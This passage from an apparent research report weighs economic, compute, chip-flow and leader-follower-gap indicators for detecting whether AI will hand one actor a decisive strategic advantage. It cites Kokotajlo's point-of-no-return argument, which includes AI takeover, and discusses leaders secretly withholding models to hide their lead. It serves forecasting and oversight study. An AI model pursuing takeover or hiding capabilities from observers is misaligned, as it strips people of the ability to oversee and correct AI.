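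The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, disputes the cause of the recent rise in US productivity growth. Its paper *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* accepts that productivity growth rose from about 1.3% a year between 2013 and 2019 to 2.4% since 2022. But output has grown at about its earlier pace, while growth in labour has slowed by about 1.3 percentage points. In the internet boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth sped up.

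CSIS's explanation is that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and have since reduced the excess. Growth in hours later slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus labour. Six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude, did not predict where this slowdown would occur or where productivity would accelerate. This is good evidence against a large AI effect up to 2024, when the detailed industry data end, but weak evidence about the effects of the much more capable agents that firms have used since then.

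CSIS also points out that utilisation-adjusted TFP grew by only 0.07% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%. The San Francisco Fed's August update shows a fall in TFP of 0.42% over the year to the second quarter. These figures are hard to take literally, because the annualised rate swung from a rise of 2.35% to a fall of 2.19% within those four quarters, and American technology is unlikely to have improved and then deteriorated so quickly.

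Other evidence from the Federal Reserve mostly supports the sceptics. In *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, Li (2026) found that extra capital and heavier utilisation accounted for 1.3 percentage points of the 2.5% annual growth in business productivity since early 2023. Professional services, a heavy user of AI, contributed more to productivity growth than before the pandemic, but information, finance and education did not. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far, though they expect large and lasting effects later. They also conclude that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI.

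The most recent figures have not settled the argument. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the first estimate, published on 5 November. On 8 December the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised that estimate from 3.6% to 4.9%, the highest rate since the third quarter of 2020. The bureau also raised its estimate of growth over the year to that quarter from 2.1% to 2.4%, still below Brynjolfsson's figure for 2025. Productivity seems to have grown faster than in the 2010s, but it is unproven that AI is the main cause. Brynjolfsson himself cautioned that several more periods of sustained growth would be needed to confirm a trend.

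Governments already rely on estimates of AI's economic effects. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares forecasts for US lawmakers, included a productivity gain from AI in its main projection for the first time. CSIS estimates that federal borrowing over ten years would be about $2.2 trillion higher than forecast if the labour-driven part of the recent acceleration proved temporary.

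### How long a real change takes to stand out

Even perfect data would show AI's effects late, because productivity growth varies from year to year for reasons unrelated to technology. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of σ percentage points. If the years are independent, the average over n years has a standard error of σ/√n. If growth then rises by Δ points, an observer needs about (2σ/Δ)² years of data for the new average to be two standard errors above the old rate.

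The table shows the result for three assumed values of σ:

| Rise in annual growth | σ = 1 point | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 16 years | 36 years | 64 years |
| 1 point | 4 years | 9 years | 16 years |
| 3 points | under 1 year | 1 year | about 2 years |
| 10 points | under 1 year | under 1 year | under 1 year |

The acceleration in the CSIS figures, from 1.3% to 2.4%, is 1.1 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points in annual growth, an increase of that size would take more than seven years to stand out from normal variation. After three years, average growth would be only about 1.3 standard errors above the old rate, so reasonable economists could disagree about whether anything had changed.

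A more sophisticated method is similarly inconclusive. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a model that estimates whether the economy is in a period of fast or slow productivity growth. For the end of 2025, it gave a 57% probability of a fast period based on labour productivity, but only 21% based on total factor productivity. When the researchers ran the model on data up to 1997, the results did not show with confidence that the 1990s boom had begun, even though they used revised data that nobody had at the time.

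If σ is 1.5 points for annual productivity growth, it is about 3 for a single quarter's annualised growth, so a ten-point rise would be clear after one quarter. If the rise began on 1 January, it would appear in the first productivity figures, published in early May. Even in those four months, the length of tasks AI can complete would more than double at the recent pace. The larger problem is that AI might bring a decisive advantage before any such rise.

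### Could decisive events come before growth?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, makes this argument in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. He asks when the world will pass a "point of no return", after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks of AI. That point could come when one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage or when AI takes over.

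Kokotajlo reasons that faster economic growth and a point of no return would both be effects of more capable AI. Each would require certain abilities and follow them after a delay. Unless the abilities and the delays happen to be similar, the two events could come years apart, in either order.

In several of his scenarios, the decisive event comes before economic statistics show AI's effects. The skills needed to win a war or a political struggle may be easier for AI to learn than all the skills needed to speed up the world economy. Superpowers may also keep their best AI off the market. New abilities also tend to appear first in very expensive systems. In one scenario, human-level AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought. A 2,000-hour working year would then cost $20 million, far too much for ordinary jobs, but a great power could afford a thousand such years for $20 billion.

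Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet world economic growth did not really pick up until about 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this comparison. It also shows that there can be warning signs before economic statistics change, since people could see European ships and forts long before 1700.

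One of the three objections Kokotajlo answers is that GDP is at least concrete and easy to measure. He replies that a vague measure of the right thing is better than a precise measure of the wrong thing. That is reasonable for a definition, but a government deciding when to act still needs something it can observe.

Another objection is that profitable uses of AI would probably come before a point of no return, so their absence is reassuring. Kokotajlo partly agrees and thinks the market value of leading AI projects would be a much better measure than GDP. AI companies now have large revenues, so this argument is less reassuring than it was when he wrote.

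The remaining objection is that AI can be economically useful in many more ways than it can cause a catastrophe, so growth should speed up somewhat first. Kokotajlo replies that growth might not become noticeably faster until AI automates something like 30% of human tasks, and that by then AI could probably do enough to make at least one kind of decisive event possible. Jones's point about weak links supports this reply, because weak links hold back an economy more than they hold back an attacker.

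The argument shows that GDP could reflect AI's effects too late to give warning, but Kokotajlo does not claim that it must. In the slow takeoff that Christiano expects, the world economy would double over four years, growing by about 19% a year, before it doubled in a single year, so people would see the acceleration in GDP beforehand. Flat GDP is therefore good evidence that an economic explosion has not started, but poor evidence that no state is close to a decisive advantage.

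### Surveys of AI use

Surveys can measure adoption long before it affects output. The US Census Bureau asks businesses about their use of AI every two weeks. But the answers depend heavily on whom a survey asks and how it words the question, as these results from around the end of 2025 show:

| Survey | Result |
|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, firms | About 18% had used AI in the previous two weeks |
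| Gallup, US workers | Nearly 26% used AI daily or frequently during the week |
| Real-Time Population Survey, US individuals | About 41% used generative AI for work |
| Executives in four countries | 69% of businesses used AI |

The Gallup result comes from Brookings, the two other American results from Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), and the four-country result from the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Such gaps arise partly because large firms adopt AI sooner. In 2018, fewer than 6% of US firms regularly used AI, but the figure was 18% when researchers weighted firms by number of employees. Changes in method can also make trends unreliable. The Census Bureau changed its method in late 2025, after its measure had grown by 68% in a year.

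Most surveys also reveal little about how much firms rely on AI. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that adoption among typical US firms was widespread but shallow. Executives also reported larger productivity gains than the researchers could measure from indicators such as revenue. The Atlanta Fed attributed the gap to delayed output, according to *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient* (Bove, 2026). Executives may also overestimate how much AI helps them.

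Brookings proposes a faster and more direct measure, an index of how much text and other output AI models produce for each industry and region. AI providers already meter this output for billing, so their customers would not have to fill in forms. If the index also covered the providers' own use, it might show AI taking over more of their research. Otherwise it would track AI's spread through the economy, which could look much the same until late whether AI is weapon-like or general-purpose.

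### Company revenue and financial markets

AI companies' revenue is harder to exaggerate than executives' opinions, and listed companies report it every quarter. Carollo and colleagues find that companies producing AI models have grown so fast that they now account for a noticeable share of the US software industry's output. Revenue shows that customers find AI worth paying for, which productivity statistics have not yet shown. But a model that a company keeps for its own use, such as Anthropic's Model 2, earns no revenue directly.

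Share prices react within seconds and reflect investors' expectations. Soto and colleagues note that financial markets have responded strongly to news about AI, while national output and employment show few signs of a broad transformation. The markets could be ahead of the statistics, or too optimistic. Even a correct forecast of huge profits would not show whether AI was weapon-like, because a successful general-purpose technology could also make its suppliers rich. If investors expected a government to take over the company with the decisive system, the company's shares might fall as its power grew.

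In 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed using long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, as a different market signal. People have less reason to save today if they expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill them, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract money. The economists concluded from the low rates at the time that investors did not expect either outcome for decades.

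A standard simplified formula shows the size of the effect:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + θ × expected growth + annual risk of extinction

θ measures how quickly extra income loses its value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1 and investors come to expect 10% growth instead of 2%, the real rate should rise by 8 percentage points. A new 2% annual risk of extinction would add 2 points.

A rise in interest rates that large would be easy to notice, but it would not show which hypothesis was correct. Rapid growth from general-purpose AI and fear of a catastrophe would both raise rates. Weapon-like AI could also lower them if people who expected to be on the losing side saved more to protect themselves. Smaller changes in rates have many other causes. In September 2026, according to Li, investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its main rate to about 4.25% by mid-2027, when inflation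 was 3.7%, well above the Fed's 2% target.

Market prices also depend on what traders know. Anthropic privately estimated its own acceleration in July 2026, and METR published a similar figure that November. Prices could not have fully reflected Anthropic's estimate before November unless insiders leaked it or traded on it.

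## Do chip flows and data-centre construction distinguish the two worlds?

Total chip sales and data-centre construction barely distinguish weapon-like from general-purpose AI, because AI companies would buy as many chips as they could in either case. How they use the chips would be more revealing, but outsiders can rarely see it.

Analysts like to study compute, the processing power that AI runs on, because it is physical, expensive and countable. Even a company that keeps its model secret can't easily hide a data centre that draws as much power as a city. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) also counts compute trends among the few forecasting inputs with real predictive value.

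### How much compute is there?

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance on paper. These are the five sites with the most compute, according to Epoch AI:

| Site | Power for computing equipment | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate, Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
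| Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 |

The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projected that spending on AI chips and data centres would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, nearly 1% of world output. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash their businesses generated.

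### How analysts estimate it

Epoch AI finds sites through news, company announcements and satellite images. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Analysts count the cooling units and measure their fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and therefore how much power its computers can use. They then calculate:

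number of chips = power for computing equipment / power needed per chip

Analysts often have to infer the type of chip at a site from what the owner is known to buy, and the type affects their estimate of the site's computing power. By Epoch's figures, a 100 MW site would hold about 121,000 H100-equivalents with Nvidia's GB200 chips, but only about 75,000 with Amazon's Trainium2.

Permits can be used to check estimates of cooling capacity. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit. Epoch thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but larger mistakes are possible. It once wrongly calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it had misidentified the type of cooling. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside.

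The 99 sites in the dataset hold an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Analysts estimate the world total from chipmakers' revenue, prices and public statements. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that most of its intervals span a factor of about two, and that a delivered chip may not be running yet.

### Why the total has a likelihood ratio near 1

OpenAI has around a billion users, and its data-centre power grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later. A company that only wanted to sell a popular product would need this growth to serve its customers, but one seeking a decisive lead would want the same chips for research and would probably sell access to its models to pay for them.

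If compute had a 90% chance of growing this fast in a world with weapon-like AI and an 85% chance in a world with general-purpose AI, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.06.

Even faster construction might do little to distinguish the two worlds. Epoch calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, continuing to quadruple compute each year would require total spending to more than double annually. That would be affordable only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Such growth would show that AI was extremely valuable, but many companies and countries might share the benefits.

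### What the totals conceal

A count of chips does not show who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while Google and Meta need much of theirs for other businesses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
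| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because neither company publishes how much compute its AI laboratory gets. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts DeepMind's share of Google's working chips between 32% and 67%. Meta's laboratory might have between a third and four-fifths of the company's chips, with most of the rest used to recommend posts and advertisements.

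Outsiders know even less about what each developer does with its share. OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 for research and training and half to serve customers. It could move chips between these uses by changing the software they run, perhaps overnight. Moving all of them to research would roughly double its research compute without new chips or buildings. Customers would notice losing all of that capacity, but might not notice losing a tenth of it.

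A different company can also take over the use of chips without the chips moving. In 2026 xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. Satellite images of the building would not have shown the change.

Better algorithms make the same chips more productive. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* cites an older Epoch estimate that the efficiency of language-model algorithms doubles every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, after a year a developer could do with the same chips what would previously have taken 2.8 times as many. Compute data don't capture this gain, which is their biggest gap for anyone worried about the automation of AI research, because AI could help improve algorithms faster inside existing data centres.

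Epoch's Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw compute grew only 2.6-fold. Analysts who watch only raw compute could therefore underestimate how many automated researchers the chips could support.

### Chips flowing to China

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so some of the trade is hidden. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang had not previously acknowledged that smugglers were getting Nvidia's advanced chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

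Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's testimony is good evidence that chip smuggling happens but does little to establish how much. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation, had smuggled chips. PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reports that in a private interview with House investigators, he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times.

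Customs records give a rough idea of how much chip smuggling may pass through Malaysia to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion difference, although the two countries may also record the same shipment differently. Customs codes also can't separate AI chips from ordinary processors and PCs, according to World Trade Atlas.

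*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China over the same two years. That would be about 2% of all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025 if each chip was equivalent to one H100, or nearly 6% if they were all GB200s. Either amount could fill one or two of the largest data centres of early 2026.

Besides smuggling chips, Chinese companies can get compute by renting chips in other countries. US rules generally allow this, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its smuggling estimates. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman citing reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

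Nobody has a reliable total of China's computing power. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the question unanswered and approaches it in two ways, by counting the chips China could have obtained and by working out how many its AI models would need.

The total could also change quickly. Crawford (2026, *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Epoch AI counts an H200 as one H100, so this stock has more than seven times the compute of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI puts at 81,000 H100-equivalents (*Huawei Horinger*).

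The delay may be evidence of what Chinese leaders believe about advanced AI. A government that expected the first owner to dominate everyone else would probably want those chips immediately. Beijing may instead be protecting its own chip industry, which would make more sense if it expects a long contest. But it could also be bargaining, or worried about depending on American hardware, and its beliefs could be wrong.

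### Narrower signs

A rising share of compute going to internal research would be more informative than total compute, particularly if customers were asking for more. A high share alone is not enough, because a young company with fast-growing sales might have one in either world. Anthropic, for example, spent most of its compute budget on research and training in 2025. Suppose a developer raised the share from half to four-fifths while turning customers away, and an observer gave this a 40% chance if AI is weapon-like and a 10% chance if it is general-purpose. That ratio of 4 would raise a 20% probability that AI is weapon-like to 50%. The developer knows its own share, and a government could require it to report the figure. A cloud company that rents out the chips knows how many the developer has, but may not know what they are being used for.

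A related sign is capacity that a company leaves unsold when prices are high. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output was growing much faster than supply. A company that kept a million H100-equivalents for itself would need a good reason, because it would give up roughly $11 billion a year at a 2025 long-term rental price of about $1.30 an hour.

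Cloud companies, large customers and investors could spot some of this from contracts, waiting lists and accounts, but chips that were only waiting for power or installation might mislead them. So far, the visible deals mostly suggest the opposite. SpaceX has rented computing capacity to both Anthropic and Google, which would be strange if it thought those chips could soon win it a decisive lead. This is evidence about SpaceX's expectations, just as Beijing's delay is evidence about Beijing's, though SpaceX may simply need the money.

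Hardened or isolated sites could be a third sign. A data centre that serves the public needs fast outside connections, while one meant only for secret research could do without them. Satellites could photograph air defences or underground construction, but only staff, suppliers or spies could confirm that a site had no outside connection. On-site power plants would be weak evidence, because ordinary developers also build them to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

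Large sites can go from empty land to operation in less than two years, so an observer who recognised one when construction began might get more than the 18 months' warning in the earlier example. But recognising one is difficult, because hardening a site would be sensible even if AI were general-purpose. A company might do it to stop thieves from stealing model weights, and a government might do it because it feared the kind of sabotage Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

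### Does compute limit who could gain a decisive lead?

The best argument for tracking compute is that it narrows the list of contenders, which would let a government watch each one much more closely. Suppose a decisive project had needed a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. According to Epoch's estimated ranges, OpenAI and Google DeepMind almost certainly had enough, Anthropic and Meta might have, and SpaceXAI almost certainly did not.

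Compute also limits countries. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China made itself. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia even if it smuggled in ten times its 2028 domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory, a vital component.

A change in US export policy could loosen this limit on China's compute faster than new Chinese factories could. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028. The think tank IFP calculates that unrestricted H200 exports would cut the American advantage in compute to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending partly on Chinese demand.

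The limit is therefore useful, but it has to be updated often, and nobody knows where to set it. If algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, a project that needed a million H100-equivalents would need only about 350,000 a year later. SpaceXAI would then qualify without buying more chips. A list based on ownership would also wrongly leave out OpenAI and Anthropic.

The limit applies mainly to developing a decisive system. Someone who stole the finished model would need only enough chips to run it, and a single cyberattack might require a small fraction of the chips its developer had used.

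## What does the gap between leading and following developers reveal?

The leader-follower gap is the time followers take to match the leading developer's current capabilities. It bears more directly on whether AI is weapon-like or general-purpose than test scores or chip counts do. If AI is general-purpose, followers should keep copying the leader, as we would expect from Ding's theory of diffusion. If it is weapon-like, one developer must at some point gain a lead that lasts long enough for that developer to use it.

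In 2026, most independent tests place following developers four to eight months behind the leaders. This mildly favours the general-purpose hypothesis, but the tests cover only released models, and the leaders' advantage in capability can grow even while the gap in months stays steady.

### Months behind and progress ahead

The size of a lead depends on how fast the leader is moving as well as on how many months behind the follower is:

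progress lead = calendar lag × leader's average pace over that lag

Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader. If the leader doubles its pace and the follower later does the same, the lag is still six months, but it now represents twelve months of progress at the earlier pace.

The calendar lag responds slowly when the leader accelerates, even if the follower never speeds up. An observer measures the lag by finding when the leader first had a model as good as the follower's current best. If the follower is six months behind when the leader accelerates, that date falls before the acceleration for the next six months, so the measured lag stays at six months.

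| Months since the leader doubled its pace | Lag if the follower keeps its old pace | Progress lead | Lag if the follower also doubles its pace six months later | Progress lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 6 | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12 | 9 months | 18 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 18 | 12 months | 24 months | 6 months | 12 months |

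A small lag in time can accompany a large difference in ability. yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on one index, matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

### Can gradual progress still give someone a decisive lead?

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a developer can gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI progress is gradual. Many people think gradual progress rules this out because they expect AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, with rivals always close behind the front-runner and coalitions forming to balance it.

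Kokotajlo argued that a 30-year technological lead was probably not enough to dominate the world for much of history, but probably was once the Industrial Revolution had begun. If the necessary lead shrinks as progress accelerates, then in a world moving 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common today. The leader would have to hold its lead for a few years, which Kokotajlo thought feasible because a company can keep its ideas to itself, whereas spies and imitators in the Industrial Revolution had decades and a whole economy to steal from.

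In a later post, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo retracted a central part of this argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, which also help the follower, its lead in ideas grows slightly while its lead in time shrinks dramatically. He thought that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

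One reader asked whether a decisive advantage depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo replied "maybe" and thought a model based on ideas would be better. If the reader is right, the retraction went too far, because the lead in ideas can grow while the time lag shrinks. Another reader suggested that leaks and spying depend on people and won't speed up as much as AI research. Kokotajlo agreed that this makes a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier accelerations, but did not know whether it outweighs the shrinking lag.

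Christiano, whom people often cite for the opposing view, accepted that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company that can gain control of its government, for example through lobbying, does not need to fight it.

Much therefore depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own secret work. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably gain a decisive advantage. Automating AI research could push a company towards that share, because the discoveries would come from models that only it can run.

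### How far behind are the followers?

To compare open-weight models with closed ones, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model on each day and finds the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The test is lenient because it counts the two models as level if the open one scores higher in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark scores. In a separate comparison of American and Chinese models, Epoch AI treats scores within one index point as equal. The two comparisons overlap because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

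CAISI, the American testing centre since renamed CAISSI, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models in five fields. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* give figures for hacking alone.

| Source and period | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to late 2025 | Chinese and American models, many benchmarks | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
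| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind, rather than eight. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored 44% against 78% on a software test that CAISI had kept private. Followers may tune their models to public tests, and when scores are near the maximum, even a large difference in ability looks small. CAISI's overall scores imply that GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro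 has a 50% chance of solving.

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, was close to the leading models on some coding tests but well behind them in cyberattack tests. It "all but erased" the American lead, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a larger gap. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. Given 41 known software flaws, it never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious kind of break-in and a threshold that matters to an attacker. The strongest models did so for 20 flaws on average.

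In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at a record low of about 3%. Two months later, *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reported that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth on the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 47, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. The index had switched to harder and more private tests in late October, and the same model had ranked fourth on the old version. Anyone who compared the two headlines could have mistaken the change of tests for a sudden increase in the American lead.

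### The spread of Chinese models

Downloadable Chinese models have also become popular. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that several of the most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, are Chinese. OpenRouter usage may overstate their popularity, because most Claude users probably don't go through it. Price is one attraction. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI put the cost per task at about $6 for GLM-5.2 and $15 for Claude Opus 4.6. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

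Followers copied a valuable technology within months, gave it away, and found users for it, as the general-purpose hypothesis predicts. But the same thing could happen in a weapon-like world until the leader stopped selling its best models. The technology that spreads is roughly what the leader had half a year ago.

The spread of AI capabilities also makes some kinds of cyberattack harder to monopolise. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. A state could not build a lasting advantage on that ability alone, since its rivals can download the same model.

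### What closes the gap and what widens it

Followers learn from publications, from staff who change employers, and from knowing that something is possible. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

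Followers can also train on the outputs of a leader's model, which is called distillation. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that this lets them reach similar abilities with several times less computing power. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. A follower that stole the leader's model weights would close the gap at once.

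Differences in computing power are the main obstacle to followers catching up. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and Epoch AI doubts that copying can fully make up for a tenfold difference. Anthropic's spending has since been growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch's *Our latest work*. Copying also takes time. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. If the leader had doubled its pace, it would make as much progress in those three months as it used to make in six.

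Withholding a model widens the gap because the leader keeps the benefits and followers cannot train on the outputs. Automating AI research would widen it further, since the leader can run more and better automated researchers. 祁 suspects that such automation already helps explain the renewed American lead. The evidence is thin, because export controls and a crackdown on distillation would have the same effect. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) cites both in warning that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

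### The lead that public tests miss

All these comparisons use only released models. Epoch warns that its four-month figure may be too low, partly because leading companies do not always release their most capable models. The correction seems small so far. If Anthropic's unreleased models were about three weeks ahead of public ones, as dprkay's comparison suggested, the gap would still be under five months.

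The gap between leading and following developers could become large without any public sign. If a leader stopped releasing models but kept improving them in secret, followers would catch up with its last public model, and the measured gap would shrink to nothing while the real one grew. A shrinking measured gap is therefore reassuring only if the leader is still releasing models close to its best. Followers may also hold models back, which would make the real gap smaller than the measured one.

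It also matters whether an observer measures a company's lead or a country's. On the index that 祁 describes, the best models from OpenAI and Google both score 62, three points below Anthropic's. Judging by released models, no American company is far ahead of its domestic rivals, which counts against a single company gaining a decisive advantage soon. But if the US government took control of all three companies, the gap between the US and China would matter instead.

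### How soon could observers confirm that the gap is widening?

Measuring the lag between developers in months would confirm very late that the leader had sped up. If the lag starts at seven months and only the leader doubles its pace, the lag takes 21 months to exceed 14 months, the largest that Epoch has recorded between American and Chinese models.

The difference in scores responds sooner when the leader speeds up. Epoch put the average gap between open and closed models at 8 index points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. If both sides were gaining 15 points a year and the leader then doubled its pace, the gap would average about 11 points over the next five months, which only just reaches the upper end of that interval. Analysts would then have to rule out a change of test or a quirk of timing, since developers release major models only every few weeks or months. One strong Chinese release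 could hide the trend for a while. Detecting the change would realistically take six months to a year, provided that the leader keeps releasing its best models and independent testers keep publishing, which CAISSI has stopped doing.

Observers would also need to know why the gap had widened, because a shortage of chips in China could widen it even if AI were general-purpose. Suppose an observer starts with a 20% probability that AI is weapon-like, and thinks the gap has a 30% chance of doubling within a year if it is and a 10% chance if it is not. Seeing the gap double would raise the observer's probability to 43%. If it did not double, the probability would fall only to about 16%.

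Whether confirmation would come in time depends on how long the leader needs to turn its faster pace into a decisive lead. If that took two years, a government that needs 18 months to prepare would have 12 to 18 months left, which is just enough at best.

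## Is the fear of missing the warning exaggerated?

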